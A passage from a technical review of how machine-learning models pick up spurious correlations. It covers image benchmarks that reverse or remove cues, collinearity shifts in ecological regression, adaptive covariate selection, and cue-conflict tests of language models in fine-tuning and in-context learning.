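*Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) introduced tests that keep, reverse or replace the cue. It used three artificial datasets, each with nine classes: coloured handwritten digits, objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto coloured backgrounds, and the same objects pasted onto photographs of places. In the digit data, every digit had its own colour in 80% of the training images and one of ten other colours in the rest.

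For the reversed test, they gave each object the colour or background of a different class. The scores below are for standard training.

| Dataset | Same correlation | Unseen cue values | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.6% | 53.3% | 38.7% |
| Objects on colours | 90.6% | 26.8% | 1.1% |
| Objects on places | 81.1% | 45.3% | 29.2% |

Random guessing among nine classes would be right about 11% of the time, so a score of 1.1% means the background colour was leading the network to the wrong class.

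These reversed tests use held-out combinations, because no digit had another digit's colour in training. Ahmed and colleagues also trained on a version in which the remaining 20% of digits had other digits' colours. Aligned examples still made up 80% of the data, but accuracy rose from 38.7% to 97.6% on reversed colours and from 53.3% to 85.1% on unseen colours. As in the dax and fep task, the combinations in the training data mattered more than how often the cue predicted the label.

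One test is not enough to judge a specialised training method. On coloured backgrounds, Ahmed and colleagues measured 43.1% accuracy for group DRO with the correlation kept and 43.2% with it reversed. Reversing the correlation made almost no difference, but the network recognised fewer than half of the objects in both tests. Of two other methods, one matched the network's internal features between examples with and without the usual colour, and the other matched its average predictions. They scored 55.0% and 55.6% respectively on unseen colours, but 27.4% and 51.6% when the colours were reversed.

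The digit dataset ColoredMNIST is also a reversal test. Colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the training examples whose colour conflicts with their label already have the reversed colours, which would normally teach a network to ignore colour. The dataset's designers therefore gave many digits the wrong label, so that colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. A low score shows that a network used colour, which was the better predictor in training.

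### Weak correlations and new kinds of image

Most of these training sets have strong correlations, but *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* examines weak ones. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on nine two-class problems from ImageNet, such as telling constructions from insects. They put a coloured square at the edge of every training image. The squares covered about 8% of the image and varied slightly in shade. Each class had its own colour in 52% to 80% of the images, in steps of four points, and the researchers call this share the training bias. At 50%, colour would carry no information about the class.

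They distinguish two ways in which test data can differ from training data. In a correlation shift, familiar features occur together in new proportions, as with random or reversed colours. In a diversity shift, the test data contain patterns absent from training, such as unseen cue colours. The researchers also created a diversity shift in the objects themselves by holding out subclasses. For example, a network might learn "flower" from orchids, poppies and roses, then have to classify sunflowers and tulips.

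The models were tested on both kinds of object under four schemes: the same colours with the same link to the classes, the same colours with a different link, no squares, and new colours. The table shows how steeply performance changed as the training bias rose.

| Test objects | Same link | Different link | No squares | New colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subclasses | 1.17, rising | 1.22, falling | 0.13 | 0.14 |
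| New subclasses | 0.98, rising | 1.10, falling | 0.10 | 0.08 |

These slopes compare networks with different training data, whereas the slope of the accuracy line above describes a single network. They show that even a weak correlation affects what a network does. The effect was present even at training biases between 52% and 60%, and there was no threshold below which the networks ignored the squares. With no squares or with new colours in the test data, performance barely depended on the training bias.

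This seems to contradict the large drop that Ahmed and colleagues found with unseen colours, but the training data differed. Here both colours appeared with both classes, even at the highest bias. In the first version of the coloured digits, each colour appeared with only one digit, and adding other combinations of digit and colour removed much of the drop. The squares were also separate from the objects, whereas the digits themselves were coloured.

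New subclasses made the slopes for the first two tests about 16% and 10% shallower, a modest reduction in measured reliance on the square. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a network that cannot recognise an unfamiliar object might rely more on the square. The cause is unclear, but unfamiliar objects may make a network's outputs more scattered, so that the same influence from a square changes fewer answers.

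The team found a similar pattern in photographs of skin lesions, where the cues were real artefacts such as dark corners, rulers and ink marks. An earlier project had split the photographs so that these artefacts predicted the diagnosis differently in training and testing. Each level of bias required a different split, so some of the change in performance may come from differences between the photographs. The experiments with artificial squares avoid this problem.

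### Three shifts, alone and together

Wiles and colleagues divide the possible changes slightly differently. Because they keep all combinations equally common in the test set, they create each shift by altering the training data. Suppose the task is to recognise shapes that come in several colours:

- In a spurious correlation, colour and shape go together in training.
- In low-data drift, some colours are rare in training.
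- In an unseen data shift, some colours are missing from training altogether.

The probability of a label and a cue occurring together is P(label | cue) × P(cue). A spurious correlation changes the first factor, while the other two shifts change the second. With only one label and one cue, any change in how often the combinations occur is a mixture of these changes.

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on six image datasets, and none was best in every case. Under a spurious correlation, the most reliable method was to train a second network to change the cue in existing images and add the altered images to the training data. Under low-data drift, pretraining on ImageNet worked best. Results also depended on which attribute the model had to predict. In one dataset of simple drawings, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unseen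 colours when the task was to name the shape.

Real data can shift in several ways at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* combines the three shifts, for instance by linking an object's colour to its shape and also leaving out some background colours, and tests 26 methods on eight datasets. On average, accuracy fell as the number of shifts grew, but spurious correlation was an exception. It was harder than the other two shifts combined, and adding either of them to it barely lowered accuracy further, perhaps because a model that already follows the cue has little accuracy left to lose.

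The ranking depends on how strong each shift is. In this study, only 1% of the training examples conflicted with the spurious correlation, so a milder correlation might not have ranked as the hardest shift. The comparison also relies mainly on two datasets, the simple drawings and CelebA, because the others had too few images for training sets of equal size. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, including shifts they were not designed for.

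### One-to-one and many-to-many correlations

In the examples so far, each class has its own cue value. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) calls this a one-to-one correlation and adds a many-to-many version, in which a group of classes is paired with a group of cue values. The benchmark contains about 152,000 photorealistic, computer-generated images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds.

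In one of the one-to-one datasets, bulldogs usually appear in a desert, dachshunds in a jungle, labradors on dirt and corgis in snow. These backgrounds account for 97% of the images in one part of the training data and 87% in another. The remaining images show all four breeds on a beach. In the test data, every breed appears on another breed's background, so the bulldogs are on dirt and the labradors are in the desert.

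In the training images of a many-to-many dataset, bulldogs and dachshunds both appear on dirt and in the jungle, while labradors and corgis both appear in snow and on the beach. The test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. The background only narrows the choice to two breeds, so a model that used nothing else would be right half the time in training. A model that used the background to choose the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance to choose within it would get every training image right and every test image wrong. The training data contain no counterexamples to this strategy, whereas the one-to-one data include beach photographs of breeds without their usual backgrounds.

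Every method that Lynch and colleagues tried scored 98% to 99% when the test data kept the training correlation. When the test data reversed it, a pretrained ResNet-50 with standard training scored between 71.3% and 77.5% on the three one-to-one datasets, and 83.8%, 53.1% and 58.7% on the many-to-many datasets. So many-to-many correlations can be much harder than one-to-one correlations, but aren't always. The researchers chose the difficulty levels by trying combinations of breeds and backgrounds, and they offer no theory of why some combinations are harder.

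The wrong answers are further evidence of which features the network used. In one dataset, it mistook bulldogs in front of mountains for dachshunds, the breed that appeared with mountains in training. Accuracy alone would not show that the wrong labels matched the backgrounds.

### Robustness tests that keep the correlation

A test can put a model in difficult new conditions and still preserve the correlation. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi) shows how such a test can hide a drawback of adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes chosen to make it fail. This training protects the network against such attacks later, but it can also make the network rely more on spurious cues.

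The researchers first explain this for linear regression with normally distributed features. Let σ be the model's typical error without an attack, ‖θ‖ the size of its weights and ε the largest change that the attacker can make. The average squared error under attack is approximately

σ² + 1.6ε‖θ‖σ + ε²‖θ‖²

The attack therefore does less damage when the weights are small. For ℓ2 attacks, which limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs, the right measure of the weights' size is ‖θ‖, the square root of the sum of their squares. The model can reduce ‖θ‖ by spreading weight over the defining feature and a correlated cue, much as in minimum-norm fitting.

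For ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each feature separately, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so spreading the weight no longer helps by itself. The cue helps only if its values are on a larger scale than the defining feature's, because a smaller weight is then enough.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on two collections of unusual images. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to ordinary photographs, so objects keep their usual backgrounds. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate even on ordinary photographs, so the researchers divided each network's score by its accuracy on ordinary photographs. This ratio was roughly the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower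 for the adversarially trained ones.

ObjectNet changes more than the background, so a separate experiment tested the background alone. The researchers pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken from other photographs of the same class in one set and from random classes in the other. Both sets contain traces of cutting and pasting, but only the second breaks the correlation between object and background. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy from the first set to the second, while one with strong ℓ2 adversarial training lost 18.9%. The effect was less consistent for ℓ∞ training, where only five of the ten networks had a larger gap than a standard one.

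A preserved correlation can make a network look more robust to adversarial attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 images in five classes slightly red and most of those in the other five slightly green. When the test images kept this correlation, a stronger correlation led to higher accuracy under attack.

### When ordinary and shifted accuracy move in opposite directions

The accuracy formula also shows why choosing the model with the best ordinary score can be a mistake. A second model could be slightly worse than the earlier one on aligned examples but much better on conflicting ones.

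| Model | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy | Score at q = 0.95 | Score at q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 60% | 96.1% | 61.9% |
| Second | 95% | 80% | 94.3% | 80.8% |

The first model scores higher than the second on an ordinary test with 95% aligned examples, although its accuracy is almost 19 points lower when the correlation is reversed. This is because one point of accuracy on aligned examples changes the overall score as much as 19 points on conflicting examples.

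Several large studies had found that models with better ordinary accuracy usually also do better on shifted data, so some recommended focusing on ordinary accuracy. Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found exceptions. Their main example was Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals.

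The researchers took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, from ten random starting points and for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every pretrained network, the models that were more accurate on familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on a new one. The differences in accuracy on familiar hospitals were small, so the researchers also trained groups of models with a penalty that pushed them to use different features, which produced a much wider range. Among these models, accuracy on the new hospital rose with accuracy on familiar hospitals up to a point, then fell.

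Teney and colleagues found similar trade-offs in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. They argue that earlier studies missed such trade-offs by comparing only fully trained models, often with different architectures. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trade-off was no longer visible in their own data. The models had almost the same ordinary accuracy but very different accuracy on the new hospital.

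They make the same objection to the conclusion in *Spawrious* that performance on the two kinds of data was unrelated. Lynch and colleagues had tuned every method for ordinary accuracy, so all the models they compared scored 98% to 99% on ordinary data, too narrow a range for a trade-off to appear.

In Ahmed and colleagues' digit experiments, the choice of validation data strongly affected the score on reversed colours. Their best method scored 58.2% when tuned on data with the original correlation and 98.5% when tuned on a mixture of reversed and new colours. Tuning on new colours alone gave 97.5%, so the validation data did not need to include the reversal.

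Teney and colleagues do not estimate how common these trade-offs are. When the shift is small, as between ImageNet and a later replication of it, better ordinary accuracy is still a good sign of better accuracy on the shifted data. They expect trade-offs mainly with larger shifts, because more of the features that were useful in training become misleading.

### Editing one input at a time

An experimenter can also change the cue in a single input and see whether the prediction changes, without building a new test set. If a program that detects opinions rates "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" differently, it is using the cuisine. The two inputs are otherwise identical, so neither is harder for some unrelated reason. The test doesn't need the correct label because it only compares predictions with each other. It therefore doesn't measure accuracy, and a model that gives every input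 the same answer passes.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this test a formal definition. X(z) is the input as it would have been if the cue had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all cue values z and z′. It is often hard to produce realistic edits. Changing the sentiment of a whole review, for example, takes more than swapping a few words. Researchers therefore also look for signs of invariance in unedited data, and which sign to look for depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

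When a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, the label causes the input, because the reviewer's rating shapes the text. Suppose the cue is the film's genre, and fans of romantic comedies tend to give higher ratings. A model that ignores genre will still predict higher ratings for romantic comedies on average, because those films do have higher ratings. A test of invariance should therefore compare reviews with the same rating, for which an invariant model's predictions should not depend on genre.

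Suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, with the review's sentiment as the cue. The input causes the label, because readers vote after reading the text. Suppose also that book reviews tend to be more positive and that book buyers vote more readily. An invariant model should give positive and negative reviews the same predictions on average, but its predictions for the two can differ among reviews that readers found helpful. Many of the positive reviews in that group are about books and got their votes easily, while the negative ones had to be better written to get votes. A model that judges the writing correctly will score those negative reviews higher.

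When the input causes the label, comparing reviews with the same label would therefore wrongly count against a sound model. Worst-group accuracy involves this kind of comparison, so a gap between groups is weaker evidence in this case that the model relies on the cue. But if the correlation comes from how people selected the sample rather than from a common cause such as product type, comparing examples with the same label can be appropriate again.

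Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews with a penalty for one or the other kind of difference. In one experiment, they attached an artificial cue to the words "the" and "a" in data where the label causes the text. Editing the cue changed as few as 1.4% of predictions with the matching penalty, and at least 2.8% with the mismatched one. In another, the model had to recognise clothing reviews and the cue was sentiment. There, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to edits.

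They also tested the models on a series of datasets in which the correlation gradually weakened and then reversed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply, ending below chance on the helpfulness task. The matching penalty gave the best results under these shifts but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. To vary the correlation in the helpfulness data, they changed how many votes a positive or negative review needed to count as helpful. This changes which reviews carry each label, so accuracy within each group need not stay fixed and the straight-line formula may not apply.

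A model that is perfectly invariant to sentiment is not always the most accurate at predicting how helpful readers find a review. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. Because sentiment causes the extra detail, a model that ignores everything sentiment affects can't use that detail, even if it would improve predictions in every test set.

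## Numerical prediction inside and outside the training range

Numerical test data can differ from training data in two separate ways, and a model can handle one but fail at the other. A model that predicts plant growth from temperature and rainfall may be tested on hotter days than any in its training data. It may also be tested on familiar temperatures and rainfall in a new combination, such as hot, wet days when hot days were dry in the training data.

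### Two predictors that always agree

Suppose that the true rule is y = x₁, so x₁ is the defining feature. In training, a cue x₂ always equals x₁, and both are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Any weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ fits the data exactly if its weights add up to 1. Minimum-norm fitting again splits the weight equally:

prediction = (x₁ + x₂)/2

The error on a new input is (x₂ − x₁)/2. If both test inputs have mean 0, variance s² and correlation r, the average of (x₂ − x₁)² is 2s²(1 − r). Dividing by 4 gives

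mean squared error = s²(1 − r)/2

The range of the test inputs affects s, and a change in the correlation affects r. The table gives the error for inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1 (s² = 1/3) and from −3 to 3 (s² = 3).

| | Correlation kept (r = 1) | Correlation changed (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training range (−1 to 1) | 0 | 0.17 |
| Outside the training range (−3 to 3) | 0 | 1.5 |

When r is 1, the model is right at any distance from the training data. If both inputs are 300, for example, it predicts 300. When r falls below 1, the model makes errors even well inside the training range, such as predicting 0 instead of 0.8 for x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = −0.8. The drop in r causes these errors, and a wider range makes them larger. As a share of the variance of y, the error is (1 − r)/2 in both rows.

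A single noiseless training example in which x₁ and x₂ differ would put all the weight on x₁, just as a single green circle contradicts the shape rule. If y is noisy, the weight estimates become gradually more precise as the correlation between x₁ and x₂ weakens. With two predictors, a training correlation of r multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²), which is about 2 when r is 0.7, 5 when r is 0.9 and 50 when r is 0.99.

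Ecologists use software called ExDet to look for both kinds of change before they apply a model to a new place. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub* defines type 1 novelty as a variable lying outside its training range, and type 2 novelty as a new combination of variables that are each within their range. In the table, type 1 covers the whole bottom row and type 2 covers the top right cell.

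### When the true relationship is curved

The zero in the bottom left cell depends on the true rule being a straight line. Suppose instead that y = x₁², that x₂ still equals x₁, and that the training values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best linear fit, with the weight split as before, is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/6. Its error inside the training range is at most 0.17. When both inputs are 3, it predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9. x₁ and x₂ are still perfectly correlated, so the whole error comes from leaving the training range.

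A model that can fit curves may still have this problem, because many curves match between 0 and 1 but diverge outside that range. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) argues that a stable nonlinear relationship is not harmful in itself if the training data cover the target range and a suitable method is available. Covering the range of each input separately is not enough, as the top right cell of the table shows.

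The type of model affects extrapolation even when the true rule is a straight line. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which predicts an average of training outputs. The forest therefore cannot predict a value above the highest output in its training data. In the first example, it would predict at most 1 when both inputs are 3.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared LightGBM, a tree-based model, with a smooth model that adds up curves for single predictors and for pairs of predictors. They held out regions from the interior of real datasets as test data, choosing regions where a simpler model predicted poorly. They measured performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

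On the 22 datasets in the final comparison, the smooth model's R² fell 0.25 less on average than LightGBM's, and it fell less on 18 of them. Two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage, and the median advantage is only 0.12. Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest that the smooth model benefits because training data usually cover one or two predictors at a time better than all predictors together.

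The comparison left out datasets on which both models did worse than predicting the average. On two of these, the smooth model had R² values of −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was about −5.5 on both. Smooth curves can therefore make much larger errors than trees where there is no training data. The study covers only diversity shifts and leaves changes in correlation to future work, so it does not show how either model would perform in the cases in the right-hand column of the table.

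### Changing the correlation between predictors

Predictors in real data are often collinear, meaning linearly related to one another, though rarely perfectly. *Collinearity* (Dormann, Elith and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which only rainfall limits plant growth, but hotter places are also drier. A regression may attribute some of rainfall's effect to temperature. If the climate then warms with no change in rainfall, the model will wrongly predict a change in growth.

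A collinearity shift is a change in the correlation between predictors from training data to test data. Such shifts happen in practice. Dormann and colleagues plotted the correlation between daily temperature and precipitation in four American cities and found that it varied by about 0.2 over decades and sometimes changed sign.

To measure the effect on predictions, the researchers simulated 4,000 training sets, each with 1,000 cases and 21 predictors. Twenty of the predictors formed four groups of five, and the other was unrelated to them. Within a group, the first predictor was a random number between 0 and 1, and each of the others equalled the one before it plus noise. Less noise meant stronger collinearity. They used eight noise levels and five formulas for y, ranging from one linear predictor to two curved predictors that interact. They repeated each combination of noise level and formula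 100 times.

They tested every fitted model on five kinds of data.

| Test data | Collinearity | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same | As in training | Most methods did very well |
| More | Noise within groups halved | Little change overall |
| Less | Noise within groups doubled | Little change overall |
| Non-linear | Weaker only among high values | Much larger and more variable errors when training collinearity was strong |
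| None | All predictors independent | Much larger and more variable errors when training collinearity was strong |

The 23 methods included ordinary regression, dropping one of each pair of highly correlated predictors, and replacing each group of predictors with a single representative. Others combined predictors into new variables or penalised large weights, and several were machine-learning methods such as random forests. Dormann and colleagues conclude that all of them predicted worse when the collinearity changed. Methods designed for collinear data did no better than ordinary regression or dropping correlated predictors.

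The exception was a reference model that already had the correct formula and only had to estimate its coefficients. Its predictions stayed almost perfect on all five kinds of test data, so most of the harm came from methods choosing the wrong predictors or the wrong form for the relationship.

Ordinary measures of fit did not reveal these mistakes. Dormann and colleagues report in their supplement that, in one example with severe collinearity, all the methods they compared explained 89% to 91% of the variance, but only two identified the correct formula. Ordinary regression relied on the wrong predictor in a group, and the machine-learning methods spread importance over many predictors.

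Spreading weight can still be sensible when there is too little information in the data to tell which predictor is right. In the worked example, relying on x₂ alone would give a mean squared error of 2s²(1 − r), four times the error from splitting the weight. Picking x₁ or x₂ at random would give s²(1 − r) on average, twice the error from splitting. This may help explain why ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, was among the better methods when collinearity disappeared.

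Dropping one of each highly correlated pair also did well, but the simulation may have favoured it. In four of the five formulas, each group contained at most one predictor that affected y, so there was often little to lose by dropping the others.

Dormann and colleagues recommend checking the correlations between predictors in both the training data and the data used for prediction. They found that a correlation of about 0.7 was a reasonable sign that collinearity would start to cause serious problems. They advise treating predictions as unreliable when the collinearity between predictors changes, unless the mechanism is well understood.

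*Collinearity in ecological niche modeling* reports a similar problem with real environmental data. Collinearity shift lowered the performance of Maxent, a method for modelling where species can live, when the researchers applied models to other regions.

### Changing the range and the correlation together

In *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, Chen, Liang and Feng (2022) varied both the range and the correlation in the same simulation. They used three predictors, three formulas for y and three levels of training collinearity, and compared random forests with linear regression that could include squares and products of predictors.

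To shift the collinearity, they redrew one predictor so that its correlation with another took one of 19 values from −0.9 to 0.9. To create what they call predictor novelty, they added a multiple of one predictor's training range, from 0.2 to 6, to every value of that predictor. A novelty of 0.4 is thus a shift of 40% of the range.

Errors doubled when novelty reached about 0.4 or the correlation changed by more than 0.9. These thresholds come with several qualifications:

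- The doubling is relative to the error without any shift, so a doubled error can still be small.
- Training correlations lay between 0.1 and 0.9, so a change of more than 0.9 always reversed the sign of the correlation.
- With low or medium training collinearity, regression errors stayed below double up to a novelty of 0.6, whatever the change in correlation.
- With high training collinearity, random forests stayed below double only when novelty was under 0.2 and the correlation changed by less than 0.9.

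Regression generally had smaller errors than random forests, but Chen and colleagues generated y from formulas that regression could represent exactly. They recommend regression only when the true predictors and the form of each relationship are known.

Raising one predictor extends its range and also changes its relationship to the other predictor. In the worked example, adding a constant c to x₁ alone leaves the correlation between x₁ and x₂ at 1, but the two are no longer equal. The true value rises by c, while the prediction rises by only c/2. The experiment's zero-shift correlation therefore does not exactly match the "correlation kept" column, where the whole relationship between the predictors stays the same.

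A novelty of 0.4 moves only about a quarter of a predictor's values above the training range. The predictors were normally distributed, and 1,000 such values typically span about 6.5 standard deviations, so adding 40% of that range shifts the predictor up by about 2.6 standard deviations.

Collinearity shift added less error when novelty was higher. For random forests, this interaction disappeared above a novelty of 0.4, mainly because their predictions stayed constant once the predictors left the training range.

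Part of the interaction may come from the researchers' use of root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. In the worked example with s = 1, removing the correlation gives an RMSE of 0.71, and raising x₁ by 2 with the correlation kept gives 1. Making both changes gives 1.22, less than the sum of 1.71, although the mean squared errors add exactly (0.5 + 1 = 1.5).

### Keeping a predictor that is not a cause

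Dropping x₂ is the obvious remedy in the worked example because x₁ determines y completely. In practice, the data may omit some causes of y, and a cue may carry information about them. Zuo and Wang (2026) argue in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* that such a cue is worth keeping as long as its link to the missing cause holds.

In their main example, y is the sum of two causes and some noise. The model can observe c₂ but not c₁:

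y = c₁ + c₂ + noise

x = c₁ − c₂ + noise

The cue x has no effect on y, but it is a proxy for c₁. Each cause and noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. If the training data all follow this pattern, the best prediction from c₂ alone is c₂, and the best prediction from both variables is 1.5c₂ + 0.5x. The table shows the mean squared error of these two predictions after different changes to the test data.

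| Change in the test data | Using c₂ only | Using c₂ and x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the hidden cause c₁ raised by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Mean of the proxy x raised by 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 8 added to c₁ | 10 | 3.5 |
| Noise of variance 8 added to x | 2 | 3.5 |

Changes to the hidden cause c₁ make the proxy x more valuable, because x moves with c₁ and reveals part of the change. Changes to x itself make it less reliable, and if they are large, it is better to drop x. Using only known causes would therefore do much worse in some of these tests. Choosing predictors with a stable relationship to y also fails when the mean of c₁ varies between training environments, because neither c₂ nor x has such a relationship, alone or combined with the other.

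Zuo and Wang propose choosing the predictors separately for each new environment. They first fit one model for each subset of predictors, using all the training data. They then learn a rule for choosing among these models based on summaries of the inputs, such as their standard deviations and correlations. The rule needs a batch of inputs from the new environment but no labels.

In simulations that raised the mean of c₁ or added noise to c₂ or x, this adaptive method had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using both predictors and 3.38 for using only c₂. Most of the improvement over using only c₂ therefore came from keeping the proxy x, and choosing when to drop it helped less. With few training environments and very noisy outcomes, the adaptive method did worse than always keeping x. It also could not learn when to drop x if nothing had disturbed x in training.

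Zuo and Wang also tested the method on hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather variables as predictors and each day as an environment.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Only predictors with a stable relationship across days | 47.44 |
| All four predictors | 35.08 |
| Choosing or averaging models for each day | 33.78 |
| Adjusting every coefficient for each day | 30.37 |

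The first method found no stable set of predictors and always predicted the average. The last method, which Zuo and Wang call contextual prediction, was the most accurate. It can gradually reduce the weight on a proxy as it becomes less reliable, whereas their own method only chooses or averages models with fixed coefficients.

This flexibility is risky when a new environment lies outside the range of the training environments. A second test used census data to predict incomes, treating each US state and Puerto Rico as an environment. The adaptive methods performed almost equally well, with small gains over ordinary regression. But when contextual prediction used a fixed set of summary statistics instead of learned ones, its mean squared error for Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for the method that adapts only the use of predictors. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training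 states, so the contextual model had to extrapolate its coefficients.

No method that uses only the inputs can handle every change in the earlier table. Raising the mean of c₁ by 2 has exactly the same effect on the observed inputs, c₂ and x, as raising the mean of x by 2. Adding noise to c₁ likewise has the same effect on them as adding the same amount of noise to x. In both pairs, it is better to keep x if c₁ changed and to drop x if x itself changed. When Zuo and Wang simulated these pairs, their method's error fell between those of the two fixed models. Contextual prediction has the same limitation, because it also relies on summaries of the inputs. Telling the changes apart requires other information, such as which disturbances are likely.

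## Language models trained on correlated text

A language model can pick up a spurious correlation from training examples, which change its weights, or from labelled examples in its prompt. In the second case, called in-context learning, the model has to infer the labelling rule from the prompt without any change to its weights. The same examples can lead to different answers depending on whether they are used for training or placed in the prompt.

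### In the weights and in the prompt

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applies the partial-exposure test to transformers. In this test, a model sees three of the four combinations of two features and must label the fourth. The first models were small transformers trained from random weights on artificial objects. Each object was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature, so neither feature was easier to learn than the other.

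To test learning in the weights, they kept every object's label fixed throughout training. The transformers then labelled the held-out combination entirely by the defining feature. To test in-context learning, they trained transformers on sequences of 12 labelled objects followed by an unlabelled one. The labels changed between sequences, so the model had to infer the answer from the labelled objects in each sequence, and matching on one feature worked as well as matching on both. Given a partial-exposure sequence, these transformers split their answers evenly between the two competing labels, as a similarity-based learner would. The sequence also contained a third label, so random guessing would have spread the answers over all three.

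The result for weights seems to conflict with the film-review and face experiments, where partial exposure did a lot of harm. The results may differ partly because the two features here were equally strong. As in the kernel calculation, the transformers may have given the cue some weight without getting any labels wrong.

Chan and colleagues then tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, using colour and shape words to describe objects and nonsense words to label them. They tested only in-context learning, because testing learning in the weights would have meant controlling the training data and retraining the model. In the cue-conflict condition, the model tended to classify by colour. They used this condition as the baseline and measured how much more often the model classified by a feature when partial exposure had made it the defining one. The model used each of colour and shape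 more often than at baseline, so its in-context learning was partly rule-based. The effect was weaker at 7 billion parameters and practically absent at 1 billion.

Making the small transformers larger did not make them more rule-based in context, but training them on sequences that only the rule could solve did. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many rule-like patterns and that only larger models pick them up. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three sizes of model, all dating from 2022. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares the two methods on new datasets built to exclude what the model learned in pretraining. In-context learning generalised better in some cases, and adding inferences made in context to the fine-tuning data improved fine-tuning. The paper is about how well models generalise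 overall, which is a wider question than which of two correlated features they follow.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) put the cue-conflict condition into prompts for two versions of GPT-3, the original and one tuned to follow instructions. In one prompt, the 16 examples were positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, and the test included positive restaurant reviews. Both versions generally labelled texts by sentiment, not by topic, length or punctuation. On tasks with pairs of texts, the original version tended to follow surface features such as shared words, while the tuned version tended to perform the intended task.

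Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the feature they tended not to use. The instruction-tuned version followed that feature in 30.5% of cases on average. Examples that ruled out the other feature raised this to 51.6%, an instruction naming the feature to 54.7%, and a short explanation after each example to 64.3%. The instruction did not help the original version, which went from 46.9% to 44.5%. Describing the rule could therefore help more than giving examples that support it, if the model can follow instructions.

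### One strength score per feature

Each of these tests covered a handful of feature pairs. In 2026, researchers ran the cue-conflict condition on 37 features of text, from the language of a passage to whether it contains lies. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could be combined in all four ways. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on each of those 663 pairs twice, once in each direction of the correlation, for a total of 1,326 tests. A larger model wrote the passages, and another checked that each passage had its two intended features.

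In one contest, the training passages are Spanish text with code, labelled X, and English prose without code, labelled Y. The test passages are Spanish prose and English code. Language and code now suggest different labels, and the log-odds show which feature the classifier follows and how firmly:

log-odds = ln(probability of the label that language suggests / probability of the label that code suggests)

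The log-odds are measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. They are 0 if the two labels are equally probable, and about 3 if the label suggested by language is 20 times as probable as the other. The researchers averaged the log-odds over the two held-out combinations to get the feature difference. If the log-odds were 3 nats for Spanish prose and 1 for English code, the feature difference would be 2 nats in favour of language.

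They then gave every feature a single strength score s, chosen so that for any two features A and B

feature difference ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings work in much the same way. Each player has one number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts the result. If language beats code by 4 nats and code beats lying by 3, language should beat lying by 7. This could have failed, because 37 numbers have to account for 663 pairs. The researchers tested it by leaving out one pair at a time, fitting the scores to the rest and predicting the missing result.

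| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the pair left out | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Stronger feature predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Sets of three features with a consistent order | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Fine-tuning changes all the model's weights. A probe is a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations, here averaged over the passage, without changing the model. Passage length, topic and layout predicted the winner barely better than chance, so they do not explain the scores.

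For probes, a short calculation shows why one number per feature is enough. Suppose that each feature adds its own vector to the activations, +A or −A for the first and +B or −B for the second, on top of a common average. The training classes are then centred at A + B and −A − B, and a simple probe measures how far a passage lies in the direction A + B. A test passage with conflicting features lies at A − B, so its score is

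(A − B) · (A + B) = |A|² − |B|²

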